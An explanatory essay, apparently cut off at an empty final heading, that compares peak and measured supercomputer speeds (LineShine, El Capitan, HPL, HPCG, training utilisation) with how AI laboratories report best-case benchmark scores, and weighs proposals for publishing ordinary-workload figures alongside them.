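# Peak and Sustained Performance as a Model for Reporting AI Capability Claims

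## The question and the terms it uses

Peak performance and sustained performance are two measures of a computer's speed. Peak performance is the highest rate the hardware could reach if nothing slowed it down, and engineers calculate it from the machine's design. Sustained performance is the rate the machine maintains while running an actual program, and it is always lower. Users of large computers have learned to ask for both. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled equivalent. Its developers advertise test scores, often the best they could get, and may give no figure for how the same system does on ordinary work. Some researchers now want that figure alongside the test score. Whether AI laboratories should have to publish it is a separate and harder question.

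### A machine with three speeds

Since June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, has headed the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers. The ranking measures speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. FLOP, without the S, is a count of operations.

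LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.736 exaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). This figure is calculated from the hardware specifications by multiplying 13.79 million processor cores by 1.55 billion clock cycles a second and by 128 operations per core per cycle. In a measured run of High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves an enormous dense system of linear equations, LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOPS, about 80% of the peak. On another test, HPCG, it reached 0.022 exaFLOPS, or 0.8% of the peak, which was still the best HPCG result in the world. HPCG keeps processors waiting for data from memory or from other parts of the machine, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes such work as closer to real scientific code.

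The 80% and the 0.8% are both utilisation figures. Utilisation is measured throughput (the rate a machine achieves on a stated program) divided by theoretical peak. The two figures come from the same hardware running different workloads. A workload is the set of tasks a system gets, together with the conditions under which it does them.

### A model with many scores

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ARC-AGI-3, one of the harder recent benchmarks, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it takes. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model that its makers tested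 scored below 1%, according to R&D World.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for a single later model. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, varied the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers) and the harness (the software around the model). The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

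| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh (extra high) | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scores anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same benchmark. The runs with the most reasoning were the cheapest, presumably because a model that reasons little per move needs many more moves. In the Standard harness, the cost was about $26,000 at the maximum reasoning setting and nearly $50,000 with no reasoning.

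The number of attempts also matters, and an advertisement could truthfully quote very different figures from the same study. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) ran each of nine models eight times on each of 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average and produced a fully correct answer at least once in eight tries on 20.1% of tasks. No model got all eight tries right on more than 2.6% of tasks.

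Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports pass@3 as capability, pass^3 as reliability, and the average for a single attempt as expected performance.

Spending limits have a less regular effect. When Benchek and colleagues raised the limit from $1 to $50 per task, only the models that had been hitting the $1 limit improved.

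### What surrounds the model

Most of the systems in these tests are agents. An agent works toward a goal on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and deciding step by step what to do next. This definition follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the repeated turns. Many authors, including ARC Prize, call it a harness. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, names each agent after its model but warns that the harness is part of what the test measures.

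Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, as opposed to during training. Raising the reasoning effort usually increases it, as does allowing more attempts or a longer run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that one score under one protocol cannot fully describe what the most advanced models can do, because the score depends on how much test-time compute the model gets and how the test allocates it.

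Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its guide that tests of typical performance need elicitation as well as tests of the upper bound, since a clumsy prompt that no competent user would write makes a model look worse than it is in practice.

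The comparison with computers needs two more terms. A maximal result is the best score a model has reached under favourable conditions, such as many attempts, a large budget or custom tools. A workload figure is a score on a stated mix of tasks under stated ordinary conditions. Astra's 99.9% is a maximal result. Its lower score of 62.7% is still not a workload figure, because ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and few customers use language models to play games without instructions.

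### Three proposals

People who complain about headline scores may want any of three different remedies, and the same evidence does not support all of them.

The most drastic option is for a laboratory to stop quoting its best score and quote a workload figure instead. Casual readers could then no longer mistake the best case for the usual one, but the report would omit the best case, which some readers need more than the average.

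A simpler remedy is to leave the testing alone and multiply the maximal score by a factor, much as a driver might discount a car maker's fuel economy figure. This requires a reasonably steady factor, but LineShine's would be 0.80 or 0.008, depending on the program. Astra's Standard score was 18% of its Provider Adapter score at low reasoning effort and 64% at the maximum.

The remaining proposal is to keep the maximal result and publish a workload figure beside it. Some testers already do something similar, such as ARC Prize, which has decided to list results from both harnesses and label each clearly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends more broadly that evaluation reports show reliability beside accuracy. Reliability here covers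 whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded request, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* proposes a reliability index to stand next to the existing indexes of capability.

None of these is quite a workload figure. ARC Prize varies the scaffold, and the Princeton researchers vary the run, the wording and the surroundings, but neither starts from a mix of tasks that resembles what people use the system for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting a curve of scores against test-time compute instead of a single number. The curve could serve both purposes if readers knew which part of it corresponds to ordinary use.

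### The argument in four premises

The case for compulsory publication of a workload figure beside the maximal result runs as follows.

1. In computing, a measured figure informs users better than the theoretical peak alone.
2. A maximal AI result stands to ordinary performance as theoretical peak stands to measured throughput.
3. It is possible to measure a defensible workload figure for AI.
4. Requiring AI laboratories to publish that figure would help the readers of capability claims more than it would cost.

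The claim about computing is only that a measurement is better than the peak alone, which leaves open how good any particular measurement is. A laboratory that bought LineShine based on its HPL result, but whose programs behave like HPCG, would overestimate the machine's speed on those programs by a factor of a hundred. If the history of computing has a lesson for AI, it may be as much about which test to choose as about whether to test at all.

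Premise 2, the analogy itself, has a weakness: a theoretical peak is a calculated limit that no run of the machine can beat, while a maximal AI result is a measurement that a better scaffold may soon beat. If ARC Prize had used only its Standard harness, Astra's best score would have been 62.7%. Benchek and colleagues are careful to call success in at least one of eight attempts only an "indicative ceiling". On this reading, a maximal result is more like an HPL run, in which experts tune a real program to suit the machine, than a theoretical peak. The favourable condition may also be the ordinary one. The Provider Adapter harness relies on features that OpenAI built for its own model, and a customer who uses those features may get results closer to 99.9% than to 62.7%.

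For a workload figure to be defensible, an outsider should at least be able to see why it covers these tasks, with these weights and this budget, and get roughly the same number by repeating the measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of use as far as is practical, for example by approximating the real style of interaction when testing a customer-facing application. That is feasible for one product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and covering its many uses would take a lot of labour. For *APEX-Accounting*, 42 accounting experts helped to build a test of one occupation under one country's accounting rules.

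The last premise compares benefits with drawbacks, and some of the drawbacks are easy to measure. The accounting study needed 11,520 runs. ARC Prize's twelve Astra results cost about $359,000 in total, which is little for a large laboratory but a lot for a university group that wants to check them. Other drawbacks are harder to measure, including delay, the temptation to train models for the official test, and the false confidence that a single official number can create.

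A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone who thinks the comparison with supercomputers is poor can still want workload figures, because premises 3 and 4 don't depend on it. Someone else may accept the first three premises but object to the word "requiring", since NIST's own guidance is voluntary.

### Who reads the figures

Premise 4 refers to readers in general, but different readers want different things. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports, as well as the organisations that run the tests.

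Buyers are the natural audience for a workload figure because they want to know how likely the system is to succeed at work like theirs, and at what price. The usual one-attempt score comes close to measuring that likelihood. *APEX-Agents* (2026) explains it as the probability that an agent meets every criterion in one try at a task picked at random from the benchmark. The benchmark may not resemble the buyer's work, however. Models with the same score can differ in price. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 on its general index, at $3.26 and $7.63 a task respectively. Buyers also have to decide whether a person will check the output. The Princeton researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant with a human in charge but too little for a system that runs alone.

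Investors are not on NIST's list, though they read the same announcements. They care about future revenue, so they have reason to care about ordinary performance, because customers may not renew if the product falls short of the headline claim. They have as much reason to care about maximum performance, because the best result may be expensive to produce this year but cheap enough to become the default next year.

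A regulator that has to decide whether a model has crossed a legal threshold needs figures that companies produce in the same way and that would withstand a challenge. The figure it needs depends on the rule. Consumer protection rules concern what a product usually does. The NIST draft that the Princeton researchers quote says that assessments of high-stakes risks may consider best-case or worst-case behaviour.

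Safety evaluators mostly want to know a model's maximum performance, because its average performance for ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get it to do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

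Forecasters need scores that remain comparable over years, but their other needs depend on what they are forecasting. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that takes each model's highest score on each benchmark. *AI's Reliability Gap* accepts this as a measure of peak performance but finds it much less useful for predicting economic and political effects, which depend on typical performance as much as on the peak. The highest score is more relevant than typical performance for estimating when a model will first be able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

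## Theoretical peak and measured speed in computers

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers by measured speed (Rmax) and given the theoretical peak (Rpeak) beside it. This provides a long record for testing Premise 1, that a measured figure informs users better than the peak alone. In 1993, TOP500 presented the measured speeds as "a first realistic correction" to a peak that no program could achieve. The size of the correction depends heavily on the program.

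### Calculating a peak

The multiplication that gave LineShine's peak works for any machine:

theoretical peak = number of processing units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as a "paper computation" and likens the result to the speed of light.

The middle term leaves the most room for interpretation. LineShine's 128 operations per core per cycle come from a matrix unit inside each core. In one cycle, the unit multiplies each of eight numbers by each of eight others and adds the 64 products to 64 running totals, which makes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Each core also has a vector unit, which does arithmetic on lists of numbers. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), which adapts a simulation of charged particles to the same LX2 processors, puts the matrix unit's theoretical speed at about four times the vector unit's.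 A program that cannot arrange its work as matrix products therefore has a ceiling of about 0.7 exaFLOPS on LineShine, compared with the 2.736 given in the list.

### What HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP run

HPL generates n equations in n unknowns, with random coefficients, and solves them by LU factorisation. This writes the matrix of coefficients as the product of two triangular matrices, so that the unknowns can be found one at a time by substitution. The program reorders rows during the factorisation (partial pivoting) to limit rounding errors. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 decimal digits, and fix the number of operations at two-thirds of n³ plus smaller terms. The score is that number divided by the running time.

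Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark, reports in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that LineShine's run solved a system of n = 37,647,359 linear equations. That takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, or 3.56 × 10²². The machine finished in 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours, at an average speed of 2.198 exaFLOPS. The matrix alone filled about 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

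TOP500 calculates speed by dividing a fixed operation count by the running time, so it bans some good ways of solving equations. One is Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the textbook method. A team that used it would finish sooner, but dividing the standard count by the shorter time would count operations the machine never performed. TOP500 also bans low-precision arithmetic that the program corrects afterwards. A user who only wants the equations solved might well prefer a banned method.

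Within those limits, teams may choose n and tune the software to get the best speed they can. An older, stricter version of Linpack set n at 100 and forbade any change to the program, even to the comments in the code. Under those rules, an Intel Pentium 4 reached 24% of its peak, and one processor of the NEC SX-5, a Japanese supercomputer, reached 11%. These percentages were low partly because the tiny matrix gave a fast processor too little to do, and partly because tuning was banned.

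HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) also solves linear equations, but its matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all the entries are zero. Sparse matrices are common in physical simulation. In a model of heat flow, for example, each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so each equation involves only a few unknowns. HPCG starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. In each pass the processor must fetch the nonzero entries from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with each one.

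As *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) explains, the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP does the LU factorisation in lower precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. HPL forbids this method. Chips can do many more operations per second in low precision because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic. The problem is also easier than HPL's. The rules, in a version from when the test was still called HPL-AI, make each number on the matrix's diagonal as large as the rest of its row put together, so the program can skip reordering the rows.

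According to *HPL MxP*, a technical note critical of the benchmark, the score uses the same 64-bit operation count as HPL, although most of the arithmetic is in a shorter format. El Capitan, the American machine that ranks second on HPL, can therefore score 16.7 exaFLOPS even though its 64-bit peak is 2.82 exaFLOPS. The note's main criticism is that halving the precision again, from 16 bits to 8, roughly doubles the score while the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. After 8-bit entries began to appear around November 2025, the organisers set a minimum of 16 bits.

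### Why one chip has several speeds

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, explains most of the gap between HPL and HPCG with a single formula:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch data. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does on each byte it fetches. On a graph, the attainable rate rises in proportion to operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The roofline model is named after this shape.

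Dongarra reports that LineShine's LX2 processor has a peak speed of 60.3 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) and that the fast memory inside the processor package delivers about 4 terabytes a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 15 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations than that per byte has to wait for memory.

HPCG does far less arithmetic per byte. Each matrix entry is a 64-bit number, which occupies eight bytes, and the processor uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. That is a quarter of an operation per byte, so the model's upper limit is 1 teraFLOPS, or 1.7% of the peak. LineShine's measured HPCG result is about 0.49 teraFLOPS per processor. Much of the shortfall is probably due to work the model leaves out, such as fetching the positions of the nonzero entries and exchanging results with other processors.

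HPL avoids the memory limit by reusing data. Multiplying two square blocks of numbers, each b numbers wide, takes 2b³ operations and moves three blocks (two in, one out), or 24b² bytes, so the processor does b/12 operations per byte. Blocks 32 numbers wide allow 2.7 operations per byte and at most about 11 teraFLOPS. Blocks 256 wide allow 21 operations per byte, enough to reach the peak in principle. TOP500 recommends block sizes between 32 and 256 for HPL and warns that blocks that are too small can slow the run by a large factor.

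Speed also depends on whether the problem fits in fast memory. Each LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of it, plus 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory that delivers about a quarter of a terabyte a second. If a program like HPCG had to read everything from ordinary memory, its limit would fall to about 0.06 teraFLOPS, or 0.1 per cent of the peak. HPL's matrix doesn't fit in fast memory, but its software can copy large pieces there and do a lot of arithmetic on each before fetching the next.

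Low utilisation therefore does not always indicate waste. If the designers had doubled the LX2's arithmetic units and left its memory unchanged, HPCG would run at about the same speed, but its utilisation would drop from 0.8% to 0.4%. People running that kind of program would be no worse off, apart from the cost of the extra circuitry.

### Three machines, two orders

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the June results below in petaFLOPS (thousands of teraFLOPS). The percentages are shares of the 64-bit peak. HPL-MxP has no percentage because most of its arithmetic is not 64-bit.

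| Machine | Peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,735.82 | 2,198.40 (80%) | 22.00 (0.8%) | 7,923 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821.10 | 1,809.00 (64%) | 17.41 (0.6%) | 16,700 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537.21 | 442.01 (82%) | 16.00 (3.0%) | 2,000 |

The November edition changed very little. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) repeats LineShine's HPL and HPCG results, and Ma's *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (2026) repeats El Capitan's. In *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), the Russian trade site ServerNews found the same ten machines at the top and called the edition the most boring in the list's history.

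El Capitan leads on theoretical peak and has more than twice LineShine's score on HPL-MxP, but LineShine leads on HPL and HPCG. Either machine could be called the fastest, and more careful measurement would not settle which one is, because the tests measure different things. LineShine's processors are only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, which limits the machine's gain on HPL-MxP to 3.6 times its HPL speed. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine built from NVIDIA's AI chips, runs 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL.

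Ranking computers by HPL instead of theoretical peak changes their order little, but it can greatly change the gaps between them. In the June top ten, only two neighbouring pairs swap places, El Capitan and LineShine at the top and Alps and Fugaku at the bottom. Aurora, an American system, has a peak about 60% higher than that of Germany's JUPITER Booster, but the two are almost level on HPL, at 1.012 and 1.000 exaFLOPS. Aurora reached 51% of its peak and JUPITER Booster 82%. A buyer comparing only peaks would have expected Aurora to be much faster, but on this program it wasn't.

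HPCG changes the order much more. Fugaku has the lowest peak in the top ten but the third-best HPCG result in the world. El Capitan's peak is more than five times Fugaku's, but it is only 9% faster on HPCG. On the HPCG list of November 2025, the fraction of peak achieved ranges from 0.3% for Aurora to 5.6% for Japan's Earth Simulator, which uses NEC vector processors with very fast memory. Tohoku University's AOBA-S and the accelerated part of Spain's MareNostrum 5 have almost equal HPCG results on that list, although the Spanish machine is ten times as fast on HPL. Ranking all these machines by a composite score would require choosing how to weight each measure.

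### Utilisation in AI training

AI developers have their own version of the comparison. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) relates the arithmetic that training a model requires to the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time:

MFU = (operations the model requires per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

For a standard language model that uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, the first term is roughly six operations per parameter. If a model has 8 billion parameters and each chip processes 8,000 tokens a second, the required rate is 384 teraFLOPS per chip. On an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOPS, that is an MFU of 39%.

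*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a review of large GPU clusters inside NVIDIA. Training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that the reviewers considered healthy. The average leaves out 80% of GPU time, because only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU.

Some of the reported figures were also wrong. One training job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but counters built into the chips showed 25.58%. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the training software calculated the work as if they handled all 2,048. This inflated the operation count about threefold, and the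 corrected MFU was 18.45%.

The error was in the numerator of the formula, not in the clock or the chips. The software calculates the numerator from a description of the model, and somebody has to update it whenever researchers change the design. In another case, the software treated every layer of a mixed design as the same standard type and reported 24.51% where the counters showed 15.56%.

### Measuring with the chip's own counters

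Pedersen and colleagues propose a measure that needs no description of the model. Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) uses two readings from the chip:

OFU = share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy × (actual clock rate ÷ maximum clock rate)

The theoretical peak assumes that the matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, work in every cycle and at the maximum clock rate. OFU estimates how far the chip falls short of both assumptions. It doesn't count arithmetic outside the matrix units, but this is a tiny part of the total in most language models.

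The researchers first tested OFU on matrix multiplications whose operation counts they knew exactly. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 randomly chosen sizes for five minutes each. OFU was usually slightly too high, because the hardware works in tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, and the counters count the multiplications by zero as work. After the researchers corrected for this padding, OFU was within two percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of the runs for every combination.

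They then compared OFU with reported MFU on 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s each. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two measures agreed less well on individual jobs. Their correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rose to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract, when the researchers left out 82 jobs affected by the two miscounts. Leaving those jobs out is reasonable for testing whether the counters work, but 0.53 is the relevant figure for how closely the two measures agree in an ordinary fleet, mistakes included.

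Some disagreements remain even with the counters. In the 288-GPU job, OFU was still about seven points above the corrected MFU, and padding may explain only some of that gap. Another training run reported an MFU of 26% against an OFU of 34%. The software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the MFU formula had left out the repeated work. Including it raised the MFU to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues treat the lower number as a mistake, but many engineers deliberately exclude this repeated work because it keeps the chip busy without training the model any further, so the 26% is closer to what they want to know.

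OFU is most convincing for comparing measurements of the same job. A robotics team training on 256 H100s noticed a low OFU reading and found that someone had left a debugging option on. The chips were spending most of their time waiting for unnecessary checks. Turning the option off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

### Choices inside the peak

Utilisation also depends on the denominator, and there are several defensible ways to calculate that.

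Number format makes the largest difference. The H100's matrix units have a peak of 989 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,978 in 8-bit. During a 30-day training run on 6,144 newer NVIDIA chips, engineers sometimes switched from mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone while they looked for faults. The switch did not make training faster. Pedersen and colleagues report that the number of operations per second stayed roughly the same, but utilisation (MFU) rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

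Sparsity can double the advertised peak. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model's weights are zero. Counting the skipped operations as though the chip had done them raises the H100's 16-bit peak to about 1,980 teraFLOPS. Most training uses dense weights and doesn't benefit from this, so dividing the measured speed by the sparse peak instead of the dense one halves the reported utilisation.

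The clock rate causes smaller but less obvious differences. The H100's general maximum is 1,980 million cycles a second, but its matrix units stop at 1,830 million in the shorter formats, and the official peak of 989 teraFLOPS is based on the lower rate. At the higher rate, the peak would be about 1,070 teraFLOPS, and a utilisation of 40% would become 37%. The chip may be unable to sustain either rate. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit multiplication on an H100, limits on power and temperature kept the clock at an average of 1,352 million cycles a second. At that rate, the chip could have reached only 74% of its official peak, even if the matrix units had never paused.

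It can be unclear which configuration of a machine a figure describes. Dongarra lists El Capitan's peak as 2.74 exaFLOPS and its HPL efficiency as 66%, whereas TOP500 lists 2.82 exaFLOPS and 64%. The lower peak matches an earlier configuration with about 300,000 fewer cores. The HPL-MxP table still lists that configuration and its slower HPL run, so it gives El Capitan's speedup from mixed precision as a factor of 9.6. The TOP500 announcement uses the newer HPL result and gives 9.2.

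### How much the correction is worth

Premise 1 holds in the modest form the argument needs. A measured speed includes delays that the peak leaves out, and it showed that the apparent gap between Aurora and JUPITER Booster was false. The peak is still useful for some purposes. US export controls, for instance, have rated computers by a weighted peak, which anyone can calculate from published specifications. But for choosing a machine to run programs on, the peak with an HPL result is better than the peak alone.

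An application's speed can still be far below the HPL result. In Dongarra's report on LineShine, a simulation of a brain with 86 billion neurons ran at 24.44 petaFLOPS on 18,432 of the machine's nodes (units of two processors each). That is 1.1% of those nodes' 64-bit peak, much closer to HPCG's 0.8% than to HPL's 80%. The report also gives the simulation a scaling efficiency of 91%, which is different from utilisation and measures how well the program kept up its speed per node as the problem and the machine grew together. For a climate model on LineShine, the report gives the speed in simulated time instead of FLOPS, presumably the measure a climate scientist would ask about. The model ran at 1.73 simulated years per day for the atmosphere and about one for the atmosphere and ocean together.

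TOP500 has never claimed that HPL describes a whole machine. In its explanation of the benchmark, TOP500 says that "no single number ever can", and that it chose Linpack because the test was widely used and results existed for almost every relevant system. In 1993 it said it might switch if a more realistic measure came into wide use. The list now also publishes HPCG results but still ranks by HPL, and HPCG coverage is incomplete even among the largest machines. In June 2026 JUPITER Booster, which ranked fifth on HPL, had no submitted HPCG result.

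## What a maximal AI result measures

Premise 2 compares a limit that engineers calculate with a score that testers observe. Nobody can work out a model's best score from its design, so another tester may always get a higher score.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested Devstral-2, a programming model from the French company Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Devstral-2 fixed an average of 34.9% of them in a scaffold called R2E-Gym and 63.5% in a plainer scaffold that the researchers wrote. A tester who had only R2E-Gym would have published a maximum of little more than half what the model could do, and could not have detected the mistake from the result.

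A maximal AI result is a lower bound on a model's ability, whereas a theoretical peak is an upper bound on speed. The model can do at least as well as the result, and possibly better. But a lucky run or training on the test questions can make the result overstate the model's ability, and if the company tested a different model from the one it sells, the result is not a bound on the product's ability.

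The difference matters to anyone who wants to calculate utilisation from the two figures, as engineers do by dividing sustained performance by peak performance. Suppose a model scores 50% on an ordinary workload and its maximum is 62.7%. Its "utilisation" is then 80%. If a better scaffold raises the maximum to 99.9%, the ratio drops to 50%, even though customers get the same performance as before.

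### Ways to raise a headline

Laboratories have several ways to get a higher score from a model, and customers can buy some of them and not others.

The simplest way to raise a maximal result is to allow more attempts. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks on a reverse-engineering benchmark in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Customers can pay for four attempts, but they get the 99.2% only if they can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with a thorough set of tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can do this, while someone who asks for a legal memo has to read all four.

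In majority voting, the system answers the same question many times and returns the most common answer, without needing a checker. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Anyone who can pay for the extra answers can use this method. It works for numbers and multiple-choice questions, where answers can match, but is little use for a report or a long computer program, because no two will be the same.

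Customers can also buy more test-time compute, usually through a reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI states in a footnote on its page that its "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The tables don't list the effort used for each score, so a customer who wants the same result has to search for the setting. The highest setting may not be the right one. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, not max. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first listed max as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, but Anthropic corrected this to high two days later.

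A custom scaffold can be easy or hard to copy. For the programming benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message that any customer could write, asking for clean code and no unnecessary test files. It was much like a message in Codex, OpenAI's own programming product. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

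Some maximal results come from models that ordinary customers cannot buy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the version tested had no production safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to test that version, because it wanted to know how dangerous the model could be. The version it launched refuses to write such attacks, so the score doesn't measure what an ordinary buyer can do with Astra.

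Safeguards can affect ordinary benchmarks too. Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions, and Anthropic offers an option that passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond with this option and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Customers can get the higher performance by turning the option on, but the 93.18% is the combined score of two models.

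The last method is to choose the benchmark. OpenAI's page opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, along with the 99.9% and the 100%. The tables further down show that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also scored 39.0% on an internal version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results. But customers can't choose their problems to suit the model, so this is the only one of these advantages they can't buy.

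### Picking the best run

A laboratory can also run the whole benchmark several times and quote the best run. That run was lucky, and the next one will probably be worse. Allowing several attempts at each task is different, because with a good checker the customer does get more tasks solved.

How much luck adds is a standard calculation. If repeated runs scatter around a true score in the usual bell shape, then

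expected best score = true score + (multiplier × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the runs scatter. The multiplier depends only on the number of runs and is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a true score of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected best of five runs is about 72.3 and the expected best of ten is about 73.1. A company could therefore quote 73, without misreporting any run, for a model that is no better than a competitor's model reported at its true score of 70.

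The calculation fits real data well. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks. The table compares the best run the formula predicts with the best run they observed.

| Model and scaffold | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | Predicted best | Observed best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 26.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 32.9% | 32.4% |
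| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 65.2% | 65.0% |

Selection adds one to three points here. Extra attempts add far more, as DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym fixed 34.4% of the faults in one try and 52.9% within five. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which in theory makes them choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation.

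Two or three points is still as large as many advertised improvements. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the researchers' own analysis, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, and few laboratories are likely to run a costly benchmark 36 times to detect a 1-point gain.

Scores vary more between runs on smaller tests, and they vary most on single tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in business software. In three identical runs of one task, each starting from the same software state, one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. A video of an agent completing one impressive task could show the best of any number of such runs.

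Quoting the highest score across several effort settings is also a form of selection, since trying more settings makes a high score by chance more likely. The effect can be small. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra's five ARC-AGI-3 scores from low to max effort average 98.7%, and the best is only about a point above that average.

### o3 and Llama 4

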